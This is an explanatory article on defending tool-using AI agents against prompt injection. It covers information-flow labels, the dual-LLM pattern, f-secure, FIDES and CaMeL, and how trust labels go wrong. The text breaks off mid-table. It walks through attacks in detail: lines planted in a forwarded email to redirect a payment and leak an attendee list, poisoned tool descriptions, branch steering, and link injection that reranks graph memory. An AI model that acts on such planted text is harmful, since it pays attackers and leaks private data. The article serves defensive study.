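# Why trusted labels and trusted models are weak points in defences for tool-using AI agents, and how designs avoid them

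## What does a defence for a tool-using agent have to trust?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It requests calls to software tools, reads what the tools return and decides what to do next. The tools may search a mailbox, fetch a web page or make a bank payment, so an agent that goes wrong can lose money or leak private data. An attacker can cause this with prompt injection, planting instructions in data that the agent will read so that the model follows them.

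Developers train models to ignore such text. Other defences use ordinary software outside the model to label data as trusted or untrusted and to block dangerous actions that depend on untrusted data. These defences can offer firmer guarantees than training, but only while certain parts of the system work as their designers assumed. Two of those parts are the labels on the data and the language models that the designs still trust.

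### The agent loop

*Trident* (2026), which proposes one such defence, opens with an everyday office task. A worker tells an assistant that Jane, the worker's manager, has forwarded an email from the caterer of a recent team event. The email contains an invoice and a few requests. The worker asks the assistant to do whatever the email asks, pay from the team's account and report back to Jane.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that would handle a request like this. In plain steps:

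1. The application that hosts the model opens a conversation with the developer's standing instructions (the system message) and the user's request. It sends both to the model, along with a description of each tool.
2. The model outputs either a final answer or a structured request for a tool call, in this case to read Jane's email. The model executes nothing itself. The application decides whether to run the call.
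3. The application runs the call and appends the result, the text of the email, to the conversation.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model, which now has the email in front of it and chooses what to do next: pay the invoice, look up the caterer, write to Jane. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Some agents also take in text from a database or long-term memory. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional step in which the agent fetches documents from a database before it reasons. Long-term memory is kept after a task ends, and the application loads text from it into later conversations.

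### How planted text takes control

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the caterer's email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed and giving a new account number. That line enters the conversation at step 3. At step 4 the model chooses its next tool call based on that conversation, and an undefended agent pays the attacker. *Trident*'s example has a second planted line, which asks the agent to send the list of attendees, with their dietary and access needs, to an outside address. This line looks like another request from the caterer.

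The model can make this mistake because the application joins the system, user and tool messages into a single string before each query. Separators mark where one message ends and the next begins, but, as Wang and colleagues explain, the model still processes the string as one sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix that properly with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (the next fragment of text) from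 the text so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

A further difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds along the way, as the worker in the example did. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that is asked to summarise an issue in a software project, finds that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the triggering text came from and how far it changed the task. In the extreme case, a user says only "Do what Jane's email says", and *Trident* concedes that no policy can then always distinguish the user's intent from the attacker's.

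### The channels

In the simplest form of prompt injection the attacker is the user, who types the hostile instructions directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never touches the victim's system and only leaves text where the model is likely to find it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems, and listed many ways in:

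- web pages, including text on them that a human visitor cannot see
- emails, which an attacker can simply send
- personal files and documentation that a model retrieves
- code in public repositories, which a code-completion model reads as context
- text that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into the conversation.

They also pointed out that an injection could get itself copied into memory and so survive from one session to the next.

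Tool results are a channel for attack when someone hostile runs the tool. Tool descriptions are a less obvious channel. Many agents now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which a server supplies each tool with a natural-language description. *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists an attack called tool poisoning, in which the attacker writes instructions into that description. The application loads the description when the tool is registered, the model treats it as part of the tool's specification, and the damage may come through some other, legitimate tool. A filter on tool results would miss this attack because the hostile text arrives before any tool has run. The model cannot simply ignore descriptions, because it needs them to learn how to use the tools.

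*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates the moment when hostile content enters a system from the later moments when the agent selects it, interprets it and acts on it. If the content is stored in memory, these later steps can happen several tasks after it entered, when the conversation in which it first appeared is gone.

### How often the attacks work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test with four simulated workplaces: an office suite with email and calendar, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. The first version has 97 user tasks and pairs each with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which makes 629 cases. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 of them. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the agent transferred the money or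 sent the email. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well.

Such a test produces two kinds of figure. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and researchers measure it with and without an attack. Both matter because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

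In 2024 the attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. Training has since made some models more resistant. *Trident* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no outside defence resisted every AgentDojo attack in its tests, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34.1% of runs. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, as reported by The Decoder, show no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan.

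I would not read these numbers as the end of the problem, and neither do the companies.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Results also depend heavily on the test. In the *Trident* experiments, when the agent had to act on the same content that carried the injection, as with the caterer's email, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 12.9% on the undefended Sonnet 4.5 and reached 68.1% on GPT-4.1. A 2% success rate is low for a defender with one mailbox, but an attacker can send the same email to any number of people at almost no cost.

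### Monitors, labels and the trusted base

Defences outside the model place a reference monitor at step 2 of the loop, between the model's request and the application's decision to run it. The monitor is a deterministic program that checks every tool call against a policy. Determinism matters because attackers can search for cases where a monitor fails. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical probabilistic monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

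A useful policy for the caterer's invoice might allow payments only to accounts from a source the attacker cannot write to. To apply it, the monitor needs the account number's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it was derived from. Labels carry that information compactly. An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Information-flow control means attaching these labels to data, carrying them through every computation and checking them before an action.

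The carrying follows simple rules. In the basic scheme that Costa and colleagues set out, integrity has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔, called the join, stands for the label of the combined data. A finer scheme labels data with two sets of people, its possible writers and its permitted readers. A combined document's possible writers are the union of those of its parts, because any of them could have influenced it. Its permitted readers are the intersection, because a reader needs permission for every part. If the worker, Jane and the personnel office may read the attendee list, and the worker, Jane and the caterer may read the invoice, then only the worker and Jane may read a summary of both.

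With correct labels, both attacks on the caterer's email become easy to catch. The new account number comes from the body of an outside email, so it is untrusted and cannot be used as the recipient of a payment, but the account number in the company's own vendor records can. The attendee list can go only to the addresses of its permitted readers. The amount due is harder to handle because it appears only in the untrusted invoice, so a rule that barred all untrusted values from payments would also block the legitimate bill.

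Security engineers call the components whose failure would break a system's security guarantee its trusted computing base. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on these components, not that they are trustworthy. They include the monitor, its policy and whatever assigns the labels. Engineers try to keep the set small and each component simple enough to test or prove correct. A language model is a poor fit because nobody can prove that it will always enforce a rule, and Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a base that includes one.

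### Two assumptions

Many of these defences rest on two assumptions:

1. The mechanism that labels data assigns correct labels and keeps them correct. In particular, nothing that an attacker could have influenced carries a trusted label, either on arrival or after the system has copied, summarised or stored it.
2. The language models that have a privileged role are not themselves steered by the attacker. The main such roles are the planner model, which chooses the tool calls, and in some designs a policy-writing model, which writes the rules for allowing or refusing them.

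In the threat model for FIDES, a system that enforces policies on labelled data, Costa and colleagues state that user messages and the agent's configuration are trusted. The configuration includes the language models, system messages and tool descriptions. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. To analyse which tasks an agent can complete safely, Costa and colleagues also assume that all data is labelled trusted or untrusted and that only data from untrusted sources can contain injections.

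FIDES lists what it trusts, which is good practice because readers can see where its guarantee stops. But some of what it trusts is contested. It trusts tool descriptions, for example, and *MCP-DPT* catalogues attacks that arrive through them. Wang and colleagues found a similar split over retrieval databases and training data, which most work trusts although some attacks arrive through them, and classed both as "partially trusted". Even *Trident*, which has no language model in its trusted base, relies on an administrator to declare correctly which sources no attacker can write to, and on tools to report facts such as an email's sender accurately. So a design that doesn't trust a model can still depend heavily on trusted labels.

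### A misled model and a malicious one

A language model can be untrustworthy for different reasons. It might be malicious, meaning that it works against its user whatever it reads, or that someone poisoned its training data to plant a hidden trigger. Or it might be an honest model, with neither defect, that has read hostile text. The two assumptions concern the honest model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise defines prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model.

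Security engineers have long called a version of this problem the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program with higher privileges than their own into misusing those privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and hears from dishonest customers all day. The employer expects some of them to fool the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds.

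A third possibility is that the model simply makes a mistake, which labels do not address. Costa and colleagues note that this happens even when all the data is trusted. An honest planner that nobody has attacked might still pay the caterer twice.

The two assumptions are linked because an honest model's behaviour depends on what it reads. Costa and colleagues allow for the possibility that hostile text will influence their planner, so their system marks the planner's output as trusted only if everything in its context is trusted. Otherwise, the policy can block the resulting calls. But a mechanism that labelled mail by its sender would mark the email from Jane, a colleague, as trusted, including the caterer's text that she forwarded and the line that the attacker added to it. The planner would then read the new bank details as trusted information, and the monitor would let the payment through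 even though it checked the labels as designed.

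## How do labels and separated models stop prompt injection?

If the labels are correct, a monitor can block a payment to an account number that came from the caterer's email. A defence can also act earlier, by keeping the email away from the model that chooses the tool calls, so that a line planted in it cannot prompt a payment. The earliest design relied on this separation alone, and later designs combined it with labels.

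### Splitting the agent into two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving an agent two language models. The planner model, which Willison called "privileged", receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written. It has no tools, and Willison assumed that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

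The controller keeps untrusted text from the planner model by giving it names in place of contents. Willison's example is a request to summarise the user's latest email:

1. The planner model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it in a variable called `VAR1` and shows the planner model only that name.
2. The planner model requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
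3. The planner model requests that the user see `VAR2`. The controller fills in the summary and displays it.

A planted instruction can corrupt the summary, but it cannot cause the user's mail to be deleted, because only a model without tools reads it, and a separate model makes the tool calls.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner model. A verified answer cannot contain a new instruction because the developer wrote the categories.

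Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the planner model undoes the protection. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text.

Two years later, a group at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw in the design, which Willison (2025) accepted in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker,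 even though the agent took only the steps the user wanted. The caterer's invoice has the same weakness if the agent takes the account number from the email.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values move into those calls and conditions. Separating the models protects the control flow. To protect the data flow, the system has to track where each value came from, and it uses labels to do this.

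### Labels that decide what the planner reads

Hiding every tool result from the planner model is wasteful, since many results are harmless. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, a system that uses labels to determine which results to hide. The planner model writes one step at a time in a fixed format, naming the tool or model to run and referring to earlier results by number. A rule-based executor runs the step. A monitor then labels the output untrusted if anything that went into it was untrusted, and trusted otherwise. The monitor lets the planner model load earlier results only if they are trusted.

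The monitor works item by item. If a search for emails about budgets returns two from coworkers and one from an attacker, the planner model can read only the coworkers' emails.

The property that Wu and colleagues prove for their model of the system compares two versions of the available information, Q₁ and Q₂, that agree on everything trusted but may differ in any way on the rest. For every user request q and every sequence of steps π,

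Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

So nothing an attacker writes in an untrusted source can make any plan more or less likely. In tests with GPT-4 Turbo, f-secure blocked every attack that Wu and colleagues tried.

Costa and colleagues object that the working system does not fully meet the guarantee in the proof, because untrusted data can still affect the plan through implicit flows. In an implicit flow, data influences the plan through events rather than through copied text. For instance, when a step fails in f-secure, the system calls the planner model again for a replacement, and untrusted data might have caused the failure.

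### How FIDES moves labels around

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, applies the same idea in finer detail. Each label pairs an integrity value, T or U, with a confidentiality value, which in the simplest version is L for public or H for secret. The symbol ⊑ orders the values from less to more restricted, so T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. The join takes the more restricted value in each part. A summary that draws on a trusted but secret company document and a public web page therefore gets the label

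(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

Mathematicians call an ordered set with joins of this kind a lattice (strictly, a join semi-lattice). FIDES requires only that its labels form one, so a company can replace L and H with sets of permitted readers without changing the rest of the system.

The labels move as the agent works:

1. The system message and the user's request normally start as (T, L). Each tool attaches labels to its results, either one for the whole result or one for each field, so that the sender of an email and its body can have different labels.
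2. When the planner model produces an answer or a tool call, the output gets the join of the labels of everything in the prompt, including the tool descriptions. Nobody can say reliably which parts of a prompt shaped an output, so FIDES assumes that all of them did.
3. When a tool runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the stored data that the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets that label too, so an untrusted figure that the agent saves in a file is still untrusted when the agent reads it back.
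4. Before a tool runs, a policy engine, which serves as the reference monitor, checks the labels against a policy.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One permits a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted:

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = T

The other policy protects secrets. It permits a message only if everyone the message would reach is allowed to read the information it contains. This limits what an attacker can learn, but it does not prevent an injection from taking over the agent.

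These rules are nearly unusable in a plain agent loop, because step 2 spreads the label of one email to everything that follows. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without attacks. An ordinary planner completed 98.8% of banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them. On Slack tasks, completion fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

### Hidden results and narrow questions

FIDES recovers much of this by using Willison's variables selectively. When a tool result would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores the parts responsible in variables and shows the planner model only the variables' names, leaving the rest of the result visible. The conversation remains trusted, and the planner model can still pass a variable to a later tool, where the value arrives with its original label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument, and a policy can set different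 rules for each argument, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing any text in the body.

The planner model often has to learn something about a hidden value before it can continue, and FIDES provides two tools for this. With `query_llm`, the planner sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. With `inspect`, the planner reads a variable directly, and FIDES joins the variable's label with the conversation's label.

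The planner model also specifies what type of answer it needs. Constrained decoding, which limits a model's choice of each token to those that fit a given format, can then guarantee that the answer has that type. FIDES makes the type part of the label and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A bool, or yes-or-no answer, carries one bit. An enum, or choice from a fixed list of k options, carries at most log₂ k bits. A string is free text and has no such limit. A yes or no is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy can accept an untrusted bool, labelled (U, bool), for a payment while refusing an untrusted string, labelled (U, string). Accepting the bool is an example of endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted for a given use. The attacker may still control the answer, so the policy's author has to decide whether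 a wrong answer is tolerable.

### The invoice in FIDES

The table below shows how the payment to the caterer could go. It omits confidentiality, and it lists types only for untrusted values because types are meant to limit what an attacker can convey.

| Step | New value | Label of the value | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The worker makes the request | The request | T | T |
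| 2. The agent reads Jane's email | The body, which FIDES hides in a variable | (U, string) | T |
| 3. The agent looks up the caterer in the company's vendor records | The account number on file, which stays visible | T | T |
| 4. The quarantined model answers whether the email contains an invoice | A yes or no, in a variable | (U, bool) | T |
| 5. The planner model inspects the answer | "Yes" | (U, bool) | (U, bool) |
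| 6. The quarantined model extracts the amount due | The amount, in a variable | (U, string) | (U, bool) |
| 7. The planner model proposes the payment | The call and the recipient | (U, bool) | (U, bool) |

At step 7, the recipient is the trusted number from the vendor records. But the planner model writes it out after inspecting the untrusted answer, so FIDES gives it the conversation's label. The amount comes from its variable as (U, string).

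The strict policy for consequential calls would block this payment, since nothing in step 7 is fully trusted. A workable policy might require

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(recipient) ⊑ (U, bool)

and accept any label for the amount, up to a fixed cap. *Trident*'s version of the example caps the payment at $5,000. The genuine payment then goes through. If the planner model had instead taken the account number from the email, the quarantined model would have extracted it as free text with the label (U, string), and the policy engine would have refused it.

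The planted request for the attendee list also fails, because the planner model never reads that line. Even if the planner proposed the message, R ⊆ S would be false because the outside address is not one of the list's permitted readers.

An attacker can still make the quarantined model report an invoice that does not exist, or inflate the amount up to the cap. In both cases the money goes to the caterer's real account.

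The email also contained a few other requests, which are harder to handle. The planner model can have the quarantined model choose from a list of jobs that the planner can carry out, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message. For anything not on the list, the planner has to read the text directly. That raises the conversation's label to (U, string), and the policy would then block any later payment.

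### What FIDES achieved in its own tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner model from inspecting hostile text and acting on it. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that they were not real successes. For example, the benchmark sometimes counts a call that the policy has already blocked.

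The checks alone were enough for that zero, since the ordinary planner also allowed no injections once it had them. The advantage of hiding and querying is that the agent gets more done. These are the shares of tasks that each planner completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| AgentDojo workplace | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
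| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse at travel because many travel tools can run in an untrusted conversation anyway, and because GPT-4o used the variables poorly. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, used them better and raised the travel figure to 68.0%.

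AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks uses. The labels were therefore correct by construction, and the zero shows only how FIDES performs without labelling mistakes. The tested version also left out constrained decoding, so the tests did not measure how much the typed labels add.

The payment policy was also looser than the one in the invoice example, because it checked the label of the call but not the labels of the arguments. A planner model in a trusted conversation could therefore have sent money to an account number that the quarantined model had extracted from the caterer's email.

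The policy can also allow an action when the model has more or less guessed. In one banking task, the user wants a new password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but left the dates and amounts visible. GPT-4o saw one large amount, decided that it was suspicious and changed the password without looking at any description. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

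### CaMeL writes the program first

FIDES lets the planner model choose one tool call at a time. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") has the planner write out the whole plan before the agent reads anything. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

The planner model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

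```
email  = read_email(sender="Jane", topic="caterer")
vendor = find_vendor("caterer")
due    = query_quarantined("Is there an invoice?", email, bool)
if due:
    amount = query_quarantined("How much is due?", email, float)
    pay(vendor.account, amount)
send_email("Jane", "I have dealt with the caterer's invoice.")
```

The program calls the quarantined model as a function that takes text and returns a value of a given type. Like Willison's quarantined model, it has no tools. The program stores the returned values in variables and never passes them to the planner model.

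A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line. It attaches capabilities to every value (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). In CaMeL, these are tags that record a value's sources and permitted readers, so they serve as integrity and confidentiality labels. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. In the example, `amount` has the email among its sources, while `vendor.account` comes only from the vendor records.

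Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. A policy for `pay` might allow the amount to come from an email but require the account number to come from the vendor records. If the planner model had written a program that took the account number from the email, this policy would deny the payment. If a call is doubtful but not clearly wrong, the system can ask the user, as Willison describes.

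The dual-LLM pattern lacked this protection. In the example of Bob and the meeting notes, the address the quarantined model returns is still labelled as coming from the notes, and a policy that requires a known recipient would catch it.

### What fixing the plan gains and costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main benefit control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if it can make only the tool calls in a plan that depends solely on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add new branches. In the invoice program, planted text can change `due` from false to true, but it cannot cause an email to an outside address because no line of the program sends one.

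An attacker who can choose which branch a program takes can do harm if one of the branches is dangerous. Foerster and colleagues named this attack branch steering and demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Control-flow integrity does not prevent it, so the program and the policies have to be safe whichever branches the program takes.

Other software can also examine a finished program before it runs. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, and only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that translates the program into a finite-state model and checks rules about the whole run, for example that an agent in a security team must get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of how, which the planner model can use to repair the program before any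 tool runs.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. Extracting an amount from an email is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own machine could do it. The company that hosts the planner model would then never see the user's mail.

The drawback is that the planner model has to anticipate everything. The worker asked the agent to take care of any requests in the email, and nobody can write that program before reading the email. *Trident* makes this point about designs that fix the plan in advance, which block both attacks in the caterer's email but cannot finish the job. FIDES is more flexible because its planner model can react to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list. Foerster and colleagues find that both systems have trouble when the untrusted data specifies which actions to take.

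The CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025) quote a figure of 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe it as much more secure than defences that filter the tools or mark up the prompt, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. *Trident* later reported lower completion rates in tests with other models.

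The CaMeL paper does not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who are asked for approval too often start to approve everything. Willison, who called CaMeL the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI, was nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

### What each design takes as trusted

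CaMeL and similar designs are strong where their assumptions hold, but those assumptions differ. The design by Wu and colleagues lets users mark outside sources as trusted, including messages from coworkers, which would expose the planner model to anything a coworker forwards. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL trusts the output of some tools but not others, so someone has to decide correctly which tools to trust.

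| Design | Data and labels it takes as trusted | Models it takes as trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern (2023) | Whatever the user types. It has no labels and treats outside content as untrusted. | The planner model, as long as no free text from the quarantined model reaches it |
| f-secure (2024) | The user's request, the tools and their descriptions, and any outside source that the user has marked as trusted | Every model, as long as it has read only trusted information |
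| FIDES (2025) | User messages, system messages, tool descriptions, and the labels that tools attach to their results | The planner model, but its output counts as trusted only while everything in its conversation is trusted |
| CaMeL (2025) | The user's request, system prompts, the output of some tools, and the capabilities on each value | The planner model, which reads only the request and the tool descriptions. The quarantined model's answers keep the tags of the text it read. |

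## Who assigns the labels, and how do they come to be wrong?

f-secure, FIDES and CaMeL all depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues could guarantee these in their tests, but the developers of a real agent cannot. They have to decide in advance which sources an outsider can write to, and their system then has to keep the labels accurate while the agent searches, calls tools and summarises what it has read.

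### Labels declared by hand

Few products use trust labels. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed academic papers and production systems up to April 2026. They found trust labelling in eight papers but in none of the 21 production systems, although 15 of those systems asked users to approve individual actions. They attribute this more to users having to reason about the origin of data in unfamiliar terms than to the effort of labelling. They relied on public documentation, so they may have missed labels that companies use internally.

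In May 2026, a month after the survey's cut-off, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes two more trials with GitHub. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol can now attach labels to its results, and the Copilot command-line agent has an experimental flag for enforcing policies on some of that server's tools. Developers have to opt in to all of these features. Tool authors, rather than users, are expected to assign the labels, and they can forget to do so.

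Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that the first release of FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, and lists this as a known limitation. If the developer of the worker's assistant forgot to label the mail tool, the attacker's bank details would count as trusted and FIDES would allow the payment.

The current documentation from Microsoft gives a safer default of untrusted and public for the output of a tool that declares nothing. Some gaps remain:

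- An individual item of content without a label still counts as trusted and public.
- The default protects integrity but not confidentiality. If nobody labels a tool that reads personnel files, its output counts as public and a policy may let the agent post it on a website.
- The documentation also describes a fallback in which the output of an undeclared tool takes the combined label of its inputs. That suits a tool that summarises the text it receives. Under the same rule, a tool that fetches a web page from a trusted address would return a stranger's text as trusted. The documentation does not explain which rule takes precedence.

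Labels can be wrong as well as missing. GitHub's server marks everything from a private repository as trusted, but an employee may have pasted a customer's bug report into one. When the tool comes from another company, the agent's developer may get no label at all. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol has only minimal, optional annotations, and that the protocol advises applications to treat tools as untrusted. The paper proposes that servers supply labels for trust and confidentiality. A company could probably trust the labels on its own tools, but an open market would need approved vendors or some form of certification.

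Tool descriptions have a similar weakness, since FIDES treats them as trusted. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a description can do harm without containing any instruction, by exaggerating how good the tool is so that the model picks it over a better one. The paper proposes generating descriptions from the tool's source code, which raised task success by 4.3% on average across 52 tools. But an attacker who writes the code can put the misleading words into the names of functions and variables. In tests of that attack over 15 rounds, the success rate stayed between 44.7% and 67.4%.

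Hostile text that the user pastes into a message is also wrongly labelled as trusted, because it arrives as part of the user's own message. Even *Trident* trusts the user's direct instructions.

### One label for several writers

Even an honest and careful tool author has trouble labelling a record that has several writers. On GitHub, anyone can write the title and body of a public issue, but GitHub itself records which account posted it. Microsoft's example code for FIDES puts all three fields into one item and labels it untrusted. This is safe, but the agent can no longer rely on the account name, so a policy could not, for example, let it act only on issues posted by the project's own maintainers. Labelling the whole record trusted would be worse, because that would also mark the body as trusted.

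Separate labels for each field avoid both problems. Microsoft has proposed a format in which a label can attach to any part of a tool's result, although GitHub's server so far labels only whole results. Separate labels also require more work for each tool. To add a tool to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of the tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the inputs to the results, and write or choose a policy.

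Fields don't help when one piece of text contains two people's words, as in the email that Jane forwarded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open challenge how to choose which parts of a model's context to label separately, since the model processes everything as one stream of tokens.

### Accurate records that an attacker selected

Suppose the worker asks the agent to find the email about the catering invoice and reply to its sender. The mail server records senders accurately, so a designer might label the sender field as trusted. But the search also looks through message bodies, and an attacker can write an email whose body matches the search better than the caterer's. The agent then replies to the attacker, at an address the server recorded correctly.

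This is another implicit flow, because untrusted text determines which trusted value the agent gets. *Trident* therefore keeps the sender's address untrusted until its monitor has accounted for what the choice of email could reveal. This works only if the search tool declares that its selection depends on untrusted content.

*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in memories that several parties can write to. A graph memory stores records and links between the people and things they mention, and uses these links to decide which records to give the agent. In one example, an agent has to pay whichever of two authors was born first. The attacker adds six links, which push an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the results, and the agent pays the wrong author. A check on who wrote each record finds nothing wrong, because every record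 is authentic.

One of these memories, HippoRAG2, ranks records with a method called Personalised PageRank. It places a fixed amount of score on the things that the question mentions, called seeds, and lets the score spread along the links. The agent gets the *k* records that collect the most. If an attacker adds a link of weight W from each of some seeds *s* to a record, the record gains roughly

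κ = (1 − α) Σₛ π(s) · W / (W + str(s))

Here π(s) is the seed's score, str(s) is the total weight of its existing links, and α is the probability that the spreading process returns to a seed at each step. The record enters the results when its old score plus κ exceeds the score of the last record on the list. The memory's owner can calculate this before any attack. Fei and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, and the predicted ranking of the changes matched the actual ranking almost perfectly.

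Six links changed the results for up to half of the questions that HippoRAG2 answered through its graph. Graphiti, another memory system, can rank facts by how often people mention them. An attacker turned 70% of the agent's 66 correct answers into wrong ones by resubmitting a few of the victim's own facts.

Filtering the results to drop records close to the attacker's links made things worse. The filter kept the correct record for only 17% of attacked questions, compared with 50% with no defence, because those links lead to the victim's own records. The defence that worked changed the ranking so that a link counts only if it touches a record belonging to the writer who added it. With this rule, all but one of the Graphiti answers stayed correct. In a memory of conversations between two people, the rule did not reduce the share of relevant records found, whereas blocking the other person's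 contributions reduced it by 17.9 percentage points. The rule requires the memory to record correctly who wrote each link.

### Harmful text from a correctly labelled tool

A label can be correct about a tool but give the agent no information about the text the tool returns. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, tested this with WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. A shop's page may run its own code alongside an advertiser's script, and the browser treats both the same. *WebMCP-Phalanx* proposes that the browser issue an unforgeable credential to whoever registers a tool, and label the tool by its origin and behaviour.

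The credentials completely stopped one script from replacing or removing another script's tools. They did much less against hostile text. The table shows how many of 80 attacks of each kind succeeded as Lee and colleagues changed the defence:

| Defence | Attack in the tool's description | Attack in the text the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
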